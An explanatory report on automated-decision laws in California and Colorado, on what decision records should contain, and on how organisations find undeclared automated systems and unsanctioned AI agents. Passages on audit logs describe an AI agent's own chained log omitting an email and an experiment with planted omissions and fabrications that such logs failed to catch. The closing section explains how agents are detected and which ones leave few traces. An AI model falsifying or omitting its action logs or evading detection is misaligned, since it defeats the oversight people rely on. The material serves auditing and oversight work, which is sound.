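The regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover "significant decisions", meaning those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that they apply only to some businesses. A business must have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

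A system substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business that believes it falls outside the regulations because its managers review everything would need evidence on all three points. Training records could help with the first and a job description with the third, but neither shows that a manager analysed anything.

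A business covered by the regulations has to tell people beforehand how the system works, what part humans play and how the business will decide about anyone who opts out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. To answer, the business needs records of the individual decision, because a general description of the software isn't enough. If it used a score to reject an applicant, for example, it needs to have kept that score and be able to connect it to the rejection.

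People can also opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. Employers don't have to offer either if they use the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To use this exception, an employer needs test results for the tool across many applicants, which the record of one rejection doesn't provide.

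### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and it can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

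The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. In the notice, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system, state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name a contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. These duties don't apply to hiring.

The Act doesn't define "primarily". Suppose a warehouse system gives a worker a productivity score of 41 out of 100, and a manager who has also read two supervisors' notes dismisses the worker. Whether the employer relied primarily on the score depends on how much the notes mattered, and the employer could easily decide afterwards that they mattered a great deal.

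Under SB 947, once someone shows in a case about these duties that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the corroboration and notice rules. An employer therefore has good reason to keep evidence even for decisions it believes its managers made themselves, but SB 947 does not specify a log or a retention period. The burden-of-proof clause also refers at one point to a "deactivation" decision where the duties refer to termination, and lawyers may argue about the difference.

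The Act covers public employers, including state agencies and cities, whereas the privacy regulations cover businesses. The Act doesn't apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management, or to some aircraft and defence work that depends on federal requirements.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. A decision can meet this test even if a person makes it carefully. The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, and applies to companies of any size.

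If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain description of the decision and the part the system played. The person can ask how to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review". Colorado defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, understands the main factors behind the output, considers the relevant primary evidence available and "does not default to the system output". However, the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only after the decision.

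Deployers must keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision. The law suggests version identifiers, change logs and documentation of measures to reduce risk. It doesn't mention records of the reviewer's work, but without some record of that work, a deployer would struggle to show that the reviewer considered the primary evidence.

Colorado's law excludes several of the decisions people complain about most. It doesn't count fraud prevention or content moderation, so a bank's decision to freeze an account after a fraud alert probably isn't covered. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business, and most healthcare organisations are exempt except when they act as employers. The law probably also doesn't cover a tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, without scoring or recommending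 anyone.

The start date of 1 January 2027 looks fairly firm. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the same date on 20 November. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then.

### One application under three laws

Suppose a large company recruits in Germany, California and Colorado with the same software and rejects applicants who score below 60. In each place, an applicant scores 54. Whether the law covers the rejection depends on what happens next:

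| What happens after the score | GDPR (Germany) | California privacy regulations | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sends the rejection itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves 200 rejections together without opening them | Probably covered, because the score settled the result | Covered, because nobody analysed the output | Covered |
| A recruiter with authority to overrule the score studies it alongside the CV, then rejects the applicant | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |

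SB 947 covers none of these rejections, because the applicants are not employees and the company is not disciplining or dismissing anyone. It would become relevant if the company hired the Californian applicant and later used another score to dismiss them.

The 200 approvals are the hardest to classify. If the company stores only the recruiter's name and the final status, it will probably conclude that a person decided on the German and Californian applicants and send them no explanation of the automated decision. To classify the approvals correctly, it needs to know whether the recruiter opened each application before the rejection went out.

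The batch creates less doubt in Colorado, because the law there applies whether or not the recruiter read anything. If the company rejects the applicant on 11 January 2027, it must send the explanation by 10 February and keep its records until at least 11 January 2030. In the careful case, the company might still argue that the score didn't affect the outcome because the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. A note the recruiter wrote before seeing the score would be good evidence for that argument.

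### Do human-review duties protect people?

Dismissals best illustrate the case for these duties. A system may flag an employee as absent because a badge reader failed, and nobody will notice the error if the dismissal letter goes out automatically. Under SB 947, someone must compare the flag with other evidence or with the data behind it, and the employer must drop the output if the check doesn't support it. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) presents the Act as a way to prevent abuses as employers adopt AI to save money.

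Critics can reply that several of these laws give employers an incentive to appoint a reviewer in name only. Under the GDPR, the UK rules and California's privacy regulations, the rules on automated decisions do not apply to decisions with human involvement. Paying somebody to click "approve" may cost much less than explaining thousands of decisions and handling the challenges. The applicant can then be worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decision, because they get the same unreviewed rejection without an explanation or the right to contest it as an automated decision.

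The laws are worded to prevent this. IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses*, a set of conference slides on the US rules, states that "Rubber-stamping does not count." But a rejected applicant can't see how long the recruiter spent on the file, and the company is the first to decide whether its own reviewer was good enough. The employers who told the ICO that their tools only gave advice had made this judgement, often wrongly.

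SB 947 reduces the problem by making the employer prove its case, but the reviewer may still corroborate an output using the same data that produced it. If the failed badge reader recorded no entry, a reviewer who looks only at the badge data will agree with the system.

Colorado's law comes closer to removing the reward for adding a reviewer, because a company gains little by doing so if the score still affects the outcome. But the law also covers decisions that people make carefully, and businesses object to how far it goes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado to narrow the draft's presumption about when an output has material influence, publish a cost estimate and give companies at least twelve months after the final rules. Consumer groups, including the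 privacy organisation EPIC, want stronger rules.

The most relevant proposal for finding unreviewed decisions is in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October. In it, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to require records of what human reviewers actually considered. The critics are right about the incentive, and a requirement like this would weaken it more than another definition of "meaningful" would, because someone who reviewed decisions in name only would leave an empty record.

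### Enforcement in 2027

Colorado may enforce its law lightly at first. Its attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, though Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before going to court. The full text makes an exception for knowing or repeated violations. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

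California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation and possible damages. The penalty is small for a single dismissal but could add up for an employer that uses the same faulty process on thousands of workers.

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI. National data protection authorities will examine how employers using candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Participation is voluntary, and the EDPB has not said which authorities will take part or when in 2027 the action will start.

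## What has to be recorded about each decision?

An organisation can explain a refusal, or prove that somebody reviewed it, only if it has data from the moment of the decision. Most already keep a lot of this data, but in logs that engineers designed to keep software running. A decision record is the stored data on one decision: who it affected, what produced it, what inputs and rules it was based on, and who or what made it final.

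### Why ordinary logs fall short

Suppose a home insurer uses software to assess water damage claims and refuses a policyholder's £2,340 claim for a leaking pipe. The insurer's web server logs that a browser saved a page at 14:06:19 and that saving took 212 milliseconds. An engineer can use this entry to find out why the site was slow, but it doesn't record that a policyholder lost £2,340, which exclusion the insurer relied on, or whether the employee at the browser had read the claim.

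The missing facts are often stored in other systems. The service that runs the model may have stored a score of 0.81, and the rules engine may have recorded that an exclusion for gradual leaks matched. The claims database has the status "refused", and the email system has a copy of the letter. But different teams run these systems, and each system may label the claim differently and delete its data on a different schedule. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem".

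OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, lets an engineer follow one request from the website to the model and on to the rules engine. But as Solozobov points out, it doesn't capture the reasons for a decision or the alternatives to it, so better monitoring doesn't solve the recording problem.

### The fields of a minimal record

The table shows a record for the refused claim, which is invented, and a question that nobody could answer if the field were missing.

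| Field | Entry for the refused claim | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | HC-118204 | Which entries in other systems concern this claim? |
| Affected person | Policyholder 55310 | Whom must the insurer inform, and who can challenge the refusal? |
| Outcome | Refused in full, £2,340 | What happened to the policyholder? |
| Time of decision | 12 October 2026, 14:06:19 | Did a review come before the refusal or after it? |
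| Inputs | Claim form, plumber's invoice, 14 photographs, age of pipes (30 years) | What did the software use, and was any of it wrong? |
| Model version | Leak model 4.2 | Did a fault in one version affect this claim? |
| Rule version | Exclusion for gradual leaks, text of 1 September | Which wording did the insurer apply? |
| Score and threshold in force | 0.81; refuse at 0.80 or above | Why did this claim fail when a similar one passed? |
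| System recommendation | Refuse | Did the final decision follow the software? |
| Who or what made it final | Handler H-0417, employee | Did a person or a service account complete the refusal? |
| Case opened and closed | 14:06:11 and 14:06:19 | Did anyone have time to examine the claim? |
| Change and reason | None | What did the reviewer alter, and why? |
| Notice | Letter emailed at 14:07, copy stored | What did the insurer tell the policyholder, and when? |

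The policyholder is most likely to dispute the inputs. If a plumber replaced the pipes in 2021, the recorded age of 30 years is wrong, and the insurer can correct it and run model 4.2 again. If the insurer had stored only the score, nobody would know that the software had used the age of the pipes.

A link to the customer's file is a poor substitute for a copy, because the file can change. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical software, has the system store pointers to the patient's data, along with the time and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. A reviewer can therefore use it to tell whether a file has changed since the decision, but not to find out what the file contained before.

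The threshold is easy to forget because it is usually stored in a settings file, away from the claim. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72, goes unreviewed because the threshold is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs both numbers to tell whether the model or the threshold caused the error. Suppose the insurer raises its threshold to 0.85 in November. Anyone who checks the October refusal against the new setting will wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned.

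People in New Zealand can also request documents containing the rules that guide decisions about them. The country's Office of the Ombudsman has warned agencies in a letter that they may need a clear record of the instructions they gave an automated process.

The record has to include the login that completed the decision, even if the law names someone else as the decision-maker. *Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guide for drafters of Australian legislation, requires them to nominate a human decision-maker, by position, in any provision that authorises automated decisions. An official can therefore be legally responsible for a refusal that software issued. If the record has only one field for "decision-maker", that field will hold the official's title and the refusal will look like a human decision. Separate fields for the responsible person and the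 login avoid this.

The handler in the example had the case open for eight seconds, which is too short to study 14 photographs, although the handler might have looked at them earlier on another screen. The next step would be to check the handler's other activity and cases, which is possible only because the record contains the login and both times.

Thirteen fields may still be too few. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record. Brandes tests each question by leaving its answer out of the record, and keeps the question if a reader can then no longer explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, work it out again or challenge it.

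The table doesn't cover two of the ten questions: what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to remain valid. For example, refusing a claim for a gradual leak doesn't establish that the policyholder lied. The insurer should record that limit if it shares refusals with its fraud team.

### Existing formats

Solozobov searched four academic databases for formats that organisations could use for such records and found more than 25, counting only those whose designers had published a definition of the fields. No single format covered the model, the rules, the links between systems, and governance information such as human overrides.

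The decision log of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that applies written rules to requests, came closest to recording everything needed. OPA logs the time, the inputs, the result and the version of the rule. It has no fields for the details of a model, for other systems that contributed to the decision, or for a person who overrode the result.

Solozobov's own Decision Event Schema adds these. It is a template with six groups of fields:

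- the inputs and their versions;
- the model or rules that produced the output;
- the other systems involved;
- signs of quality, such as the model's confidence;
- any human override, with the original output and the reason for the change;
- times and data for detecting tampering.

Only ten fields are compulsory, and an organisation can choose how much more to store. Solozobov estimates that the lightest version takes 200 to 500 bytes per record and the full version 5 to 20 kilobytes. The lightest version leaves out the inputs and the model version, so an insurer that used it couldn't answer the policyholder with the old pipes. Even at 20 kilobytes each, a million full records would take up about 20 gigabytes, so an insurer has little reason to store less. The lighter versions make more sense for systems that make thousands of decisions a second.

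The schema grew out of work on fraud detection and compliance systems, and it fits decisions about people less well. It has no dedicated field for the affected person, the notice or the time a reviewer opened the case. The reviewer's identity is required only if the reviewer overrides the output or the organisation classes the whole decision as a human one. If a handler approves the software's refusal unchanged, the insurer can record "no override" and leave the handler out. A nominal review, a careful review that ended in agreement and no review could then produce identical records. An organisation that adopts the schema should require the reviewer's login and both times for every case.

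### Six questions from an auditor

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested how much difference a richer record makes. Chernov had built a prototype that chooses between several ways of carrying out a request and stores a "decision artifact", which lists the options, the result of the policy checks on each and the final choice. The comparison was with an admission log. An admission system receives one proposed change to a computer cluster, accepts or rejects it, and logs the result. Chernov asked which questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

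| Question | Decision artefact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable option available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor work out the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

Chernov also recomputed ten decisions from their artefacts and got the original choice every time. The method took the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy checks, and the artefact already contained both the ranking and the check results. The test therefore shows only that each choice followed from the recorded results, not that those results were correct. Chernov tested the policy checks separately, and they matched the published answers in all 42 cases that the prototype could express.

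The comparison has other weaknesses. Chernov tested his own system and chose the questions himself, and several of them ask about a choice between options, which an admission system never makes. The decisions were about software configurations rather than people. The prototype also didn't store some of what Chernov's definition of an artefact requires. It recorded nothing about the circumstances of the decision, and policy versions appeared only in the text of rejection messages.

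The questions about alternatives are still useful for an insurer. It could have paid part of the claim or asked for a plumber's report before deciding. If the record contains only "refuse", nobody can tell whether the software or the handler considered either option.

### Records of the process around a decision

Even a complete record of the refused claim wouldn't show why the insurer set the threshold at 0.80, or whether anyone had tested the model on older houses. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should keep records of the whole process, so someone can review both a single decision and the system that produced it. They call this reviewability.

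The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts there generally examine whether the body reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. For example, the body must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A reviewer can check much of this without understanding how the model works, by looking at which factors its designers selected and what data went in. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach to private companies, but don't suggest that the same legal standards bind those companies.

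They divide the process into four stages. For the insurer, the records might include:

- **Commissioning:** why it wanted the software, its impact assessment, and the supplier's contract, including any right to obtain the supplier's records.
- **Model building:** which past claims the developers used, how they cleaned the data, and how the model performed in tests.
- **Decision-making:** what handlers see on their screens, the record of each claim, and what happened to the policyholder afterwards.
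- **Investigation:** audits, their findings, and what the insurer disclosed to whom.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the decision-making stage show what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. They also advise against recording everything, since investigators can lose the important entries among millions of trivial ones, and large stores of personal data create privacy risks. They recommend that an organisation work out who is likely to ask for an explanation and what those people would need. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the organisation's judgement, and the paper does not prescribe a format. An organisation that doesn't think it makes automated decisions will not expect anyone to ask about them, so it may not record what is needed to explain them. A fixed minimum record for every consequential decision guards against this.

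### Joining separate systems

If every system uses the same case identifier, the insurer can keep its data in separate databases. The claims system creates the identifier when the claim arrives and sends it with each request. The model service, the rules engine and the email system each write it into their own logs. An investigator can then search every log for a case identifier, such as HC-118204, and sort the results by time. Each decision also needs its own identifier, because one claim can lead to a refusal in October and a different decision on appeal in December.

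*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a similar design for AI-generated descriptions of data. A shared session identifier connects the evidence, the arguments and the decision, so an auditor can retrieve them with one query instead of matching logs and tickets by hand.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of records with and without the identifier. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Its policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the attachment, and to be stored on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log, the approval server and the mail gateway show the same recipient and attachment hash, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm", but the approval server has no matching entry. That email broke the policy, provided the server's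 log is complete.

The agent's entry for another email lacks the identifier, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this case "undecidable", because the approval may have existed even though no record of it survives. Likewise, if the insurer has lost the log of who opened which claim that afternoon, an auditor should report that nobody can tell whether the handler read the claim, and should report the lost log as a separate failing.

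Problems with records are fairly common. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, but 47% said it still kept some records by hand. Sixteen percent had found problems in the records, including missing details and inconsistencies between systems that they could not reconcile. The respondents were recruited online and described their own workplaces, so their organisations may have more problems than they had noticed.

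### Detecting changes and omissions

One respondent to the same survey described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. An organisation can make this harder by using append-only storage, in which staff can add entries but can't edit or delete them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests enforcing that restriction through database permissions. If an entry is wrong, staff add a correction that refers to it.

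A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, so if someone later changes the threshold in one record from 0.80 to 0.75, that record's hash no longer matches the copy in the next. Someone who controls the whole chain could easily hide the change by recomputing every later hash. To detect this, the insurer can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, who can compare it with the chain later.

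None of this reveals a decision that the system never recorded. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed and chained log passes every check but lists three emails, when the mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

The remedy is a second record, written by a system that the first team doesn't control. The insurer could compare its decision records with the refusal letters that its email gateway sent. If the gateway sent 1,204 refusal letters in a month but the insurer recorded only 1,196 refusals, eight refusals need explaining. The insurer should also check for recorded refusals without letters, because those policyholders may not know they were refused.

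A record can also be useless even if it exists and nobody has altered it. Brandes blanked out as much of a record as its template allowed, and it still passed the template's automatic check, although all 19 fields that answer his questions were empty. Stricter checks caught the blanks but passed a false record that described a disputed decision as unanimous.

Brandes then looked at 25 real statements from an EU database in which online platforms give their reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts of the case. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so the count is approximate, but the blank and formulaic entries are easy to recognise. Someone has to read a sample of records, because a compulsory field can be filled in without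 explaining the decision.

### What nobody can recover later

The insurer can recover some of the missing data, for example by finding the letter in a backup or asking the policyholder for the photographs again. But if the claims system doesn't log when employees open a file, an investigator can't later tell from that system whether the handler looked at this one. An overwritten threshold can't be recovered either if nobody kept the old value. A version number such as "4.2" helps only if the insurer has also kept model 4.2, so that it can run the claim again.

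Privacy measures can cause the same loss. Solozobov recommends storing hashes in place of personal data, but acknowledges that an auditor can't read the inputs from their hashes. Once the insurer deletes the originals, the auditor can only check whether two sets of inputs match. For inputs that an auditor may need to read, Solozobov suggests encrypting the data and having a third party hold the key. The age of the pipes is one such input.

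Reasons are also hard to recover. A handler who processed 200 claims in a day won't remember one of them months later, and any explanation written then may be a guess that fits the outcome. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court took a similar view of government agencies in 2020. It held that judges should review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and that reasons supplied afterwards are suspect. An agency may elaborate on its original reason but can't add new ones.

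No record will show what the handler understood, or how a complex model arrived at 0.81. Solozobov accepts that trace data alone can't distinguish a substantive human override from a ceremonial one. An organisation that can't build everything at once should first store what its systems currently overwrite or never log, especially thresholds and the times at which employees open files, because this data can't be recovered later. It can connect its systems and improve its reports next year.

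## How can undeclared systems be found?

An organisation can only keep decision records for systems it knows about, and its inventory may leave some out. It can look for the missing systems by starting from outcomes, such as refused loans and closed accounts, and tracing what produced them. It can also start from technology, such as connections to AI services, and check whether anything happens to people as a result. Starting from outcomes is usually better because everything that search finds already concerns a person, whereas a technology search also finds tools such as meeting summarisers and coding assistants.

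### Starting from outcomes

Suppose a bank wants to find every system that refuses loans, freezes or closes accounts, or raises interest rates. It could proceed as follows:

1. List what the bank can do to a customer. Complaints staff are useful here because they hear about outcomes that managers forget.
2. Find where the bank's systems write each outcome. It may be a status column with values such as "declined" or "frozen", a price column, or an email template that begins "We're sorry to tell you".
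3. Take one week and count the changes made by each login.
4. Trace each service account to the program that uses it, through the job scheduler, the server logs or the source code.
5. Read the program to find the rule, model or outside score that determined the outcome.

For frozen accounts, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Login that wrote the freeze | Freezes in a week | What the bank finds |
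|---|---|---|
| Fraud service account | 1,840 | The fraud model, which is in the inventory |
| Batch service account | 412 | A nightly script that freezes accounts with expired identity documents, which is not in the inventory |
| 37 employees | 265 | Freezes after phone calls and investigations |
| One employee, always between 02:00 and 02:05 | 196 | A macro that an analyst scheduled under their own password |

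The script and the macro contain no AI, so a questionnaire about AI would have missed them. Tracing outcomes finds them because it doesn't depend on how a system works or whether anybody thinks of it as automated. The last row shows why staff logins should be checked too, since software can also run under them, and AI agents increasingly do.

This search misses outcomes that no system records. If a lender's software sorts applications by score and staff never reach the lowest-scoring ones, those applicants get no loan, but no table contains the word "declined". A personalised price may have appeared only on a web page that the customer has since closed. The search can also stop too early, because the program that writes "declined" may only pass on the result of an outside score, as in the SCHUFA case.

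To run the search, the bank needs read access to the structure and change history of its databases, its message templates, and a list of its service accounts. Counts for each login are enough at this stage, so it doesn't need customers' names. Many tables store only the current status and the last login to change it, so when an employee later corrects a typing error, their login can replace that of the program that refused the loan. The database's transaction log may still have the original entry, but often only for a short time. If a supplier hosts the table, as many recruitment platforms do, the organisation needs an export from the supplier, but its contract may not entitle it to one.

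### Rebuilding the workflow from event logs

A login shows what wrote the outcome but not what happened beforehand. Process mining shows the earlier steps by reconstructing the workflow from event logs. Each log entry needs a case identifier, the name of a step and a time, and preferably a login. The software groups the entries by case, sorts each group by time, and counts how many cases followed each sequence of steps. If thousands of cases went from "received" to "declined" with no employee's step in between, that sequence will be among the most common.

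In *Process Mining Applied to the BPI Challenge 2012*, Bose and van der Aalst analysed a log of 13,087 loan and overdraft applications at a Dutch financial company between October 2011 and March 2012. The log contained 262,200 events and 69 logins, identified only by number. Login 112 was active every day and at all hours, so they inferred that it belonged to a machine. The login had declined 3,429 applications and approved three.

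Login 112 therefore accounted for 26% of all applications and 45% of the 7,635 that the lender declined. Molka, Gilani and Zeng, in *Dotted Chart and Control-Flow Analysis for a Loan Application Process*, studied the same log and found that the most common route had just three events, which were submitted, partly submitted and declined. The system completed this route within a minute of the application. An approval came only after at least 17 other steps and a lot of work by the lender's staff. Apparently no employee handled the refusals that a quarter of applicants received.

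The researchers could work out which login was automated and where the refusals happened without being told, and they could also identify cases that deserved a closer look. Another 14% of applications were refused within a few minutes of an employee looking at them, and an auditor would want to know what the employee did in those minutes. Bose and van der Aalst also recommend investigating the three automated approvals, because only a handful of people otherwise approved applications.

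However, about 7% of events in the log had no login, and those events were spread over 27% of the applications. If a refusal has no login, the log can't show whether a person or a program made it. Molka and colleagues would also have liked to know how the lender meant the process to work.

### Comparing the log with the policy

If a policy does describe the intended process, an organisation can use conformance checking to test cases against it. *Conformance checking* (2020), a review of 37 articles, describes this as comparing the cases in a log with a process model and analysing the deviations. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) explains the usual technique, called alignment. The software lines up the recorded steps with the steps in the model and inserts a "skip" wherever a step on one side has no counterpart on the other.

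Suppose the bank's policy says that an analyst must open and confirm every fraud alert before the bank freezes an account. One case might align like this:

| Policy | Alert | Analyst opens case | Analyst confirms | Account frozen | Letter sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Alert | *skip* | *skip* | Account frozen | Letter sent |

If each skip adds one point, this case scores 2. Several alignments are often possible, so the software uses the one with the lowest score. Adding up the skips over a year's cases shows which steps employees miss most often.

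The total can mislead, though. In another case, the bank could freeze the account first and the analyst could open and confirm the alert an hour later. The lowest-scoring alignment treats the freeze as a step in the wrong place, with one skip in the log and one in the policy, so this late review also scores 2, the same as the case in which nobody reviewed the freeze. The bank has to look at which steps the software skipped, and it should search separately for freezes that precede the analyst's first action.

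Process mining has an advantage over asking staff what they do. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, points out that the information system records the data automatically and independently of the person under audit. But *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) describes event logs as partial traces that are shaped by policies and incentives and have missing observations. An analyst who reads the file on paper leaves no event in the log. Timestamps that record only the date can also make it impossible to tell whether the review or the freeze came first.

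This method is also more intrusive than counting logins, because the organisation has to join logs from several systems under one case identifier and look at what individual employees did and when.

### Starting from technology

The other direction begins with signs that software is running or that somebody bought it. No single place shows everything:

| Where to look | What it catches | What it misses | Access needed |
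|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to AI services | Programs that send data to a model provider, and how often | Models on the organisation's own machines, fixed rules | Provider bills, lists of access keys, gateway logs |
| Network connections | Data going to outside scoring or AI companies | The purpose of the data, laptops on other networks | Proxy and firewall logs |
| Scheduled jobs | Scripts that apply rules to many people overnight | Programs that run when a customer clicks a button | Administrator rights on servers and schedulers |
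| Workflow tools | Automations that office staff built without programmers | Automations in personal accounts | Administrator rights in each tool |
| Source code | Thresholds, rules and commands that write outcomes | Bought software, scripts outside the shared code store | Read access to the code |
| Purchase records | Paid products, including ones everybody has forgotten | Free tools, trials, features inside a larger product | Invoices, contracts, card statements |
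| Features in bought software | Scoring or automatic rejection that somebody switched on | Processing that the supplier doesn't disclose | Settings, their change history, the supplier's answers |

Workflow tools deserve more attention than they usually get. In an afternoon, a housing officer can use one to connect an online form to a spreadsheet and an email account, and add a rule that sends a refusal to anyone with fewer than 40 points. The officer doesn't need a programmer, a budget or a new contract, so the rule won't appear in purchase records or the source code.

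Bought software may already be in the inventory, so the organisation needs to look for features that somebody has switched on. For example, an export of a recruitment tool's settings would show that it now rejects every applicant who scores below 60, and the change history would show when this started and who switched it on. The organisation should ask for both, because the current settings can't show a feature that a recruiter used in March and turned off in May.

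Network searches depend on knowing what to look for. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that matches traffic against a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud applications and, by design, can't discover any others. A network log also shows a connection but not the program that made it, so an approved chatbot and an unapproved CV screener look identical if they call the same AI provider. A model that runs on the organisation's own hardware may make no outside connection.

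*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a continuous search that combines several of these signals. The search would scan network traffic, calls between programs, browser extensions, links between online services, and the permissions that let one application read another's data. To recognise services that no catalogue lists, it would use patterns such as response time. The idea is reasonable, but the paper reports no test of it.

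Organisations should also ask their staff, which is cheaper than the methods above, but many people won't answer candidly. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

### An AI tool is not yet a decision

None of the technology searches can show that a system makes decisions about people. If a bank finds 60 connections to AI services, 40 might come from programmers' coding assistants and 15 from tools that translate or summarise documents. The spreadsheet that refuses 300 tenants a year doesn't connect to an AI service, so the search would miss it.

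Somebody therefore has to trace where each tool's output goes. A program might send loan applications to a language model and receive summaries. An employee may read each summary along with the application and then decide, or another program may search the summary for the words "high risk" and write "declined". Both arrangements produce the same network traffic, but only the second refuses applicants without a person being involved. Whoever traces the output is looking for a write to one of the outcome tables or a message to the customer, so a bank that has already listed its outcomes will get through its 60 connections much faster.

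Traffic volume is a poor guide to which systems to investigate first. A coding assistant may call a model thousands of times a day without affecting any customer, while a program that terminates contracts may run only once a month.

### Detecting AI agents on company computers

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published the most detailed recent test of a technology search, which looked for unsanctioned AI agents on Windows computers. They define an agent as software that calls a language model, turns its output into actions in a loop, and has tools to carry out those actions, such as the ability to run commands.

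They sort what an organisation may find into nine classes:

- coding agents that run from the command line;
- desktop agents;
- code editors built around AI;
- AI assistants inside other editors;
- programs that run language models locally;
- browsers and browser extensions that act for the user;
- software frameworks for building agents;
- home-made agents;
- supporting infrastructure, such as servers that give agents access to tools.

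An AI agent on a Windows computer can leave evidence in up to six layers: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, its installation, its configuration, and Windows' record of past activity. A commercial agent is fairly easy to find. On the test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short home-made Python script that behaved the same way left only two traces, a connection to an AI provider and a command window. An inventory of installed software would have listed Claude Code but missed the script.

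Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an AI agent. For any agent, one can write a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to an ordinary service instead of an AI provider. A detector that checks only processes and the existence of connections has to flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. Their tool, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service the program connects to, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

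They tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, and ran each of them five times. Three of the harmless programs were behavioural twins, five were routine programming tasks, and one imitated a situation that had fooled an earlier version of the tool. They also compared it with three simpler detectors. The table gives the result in the majority of runs with an ordinary user's rights:

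| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script with a secure web connection that also runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with such a connection that also runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

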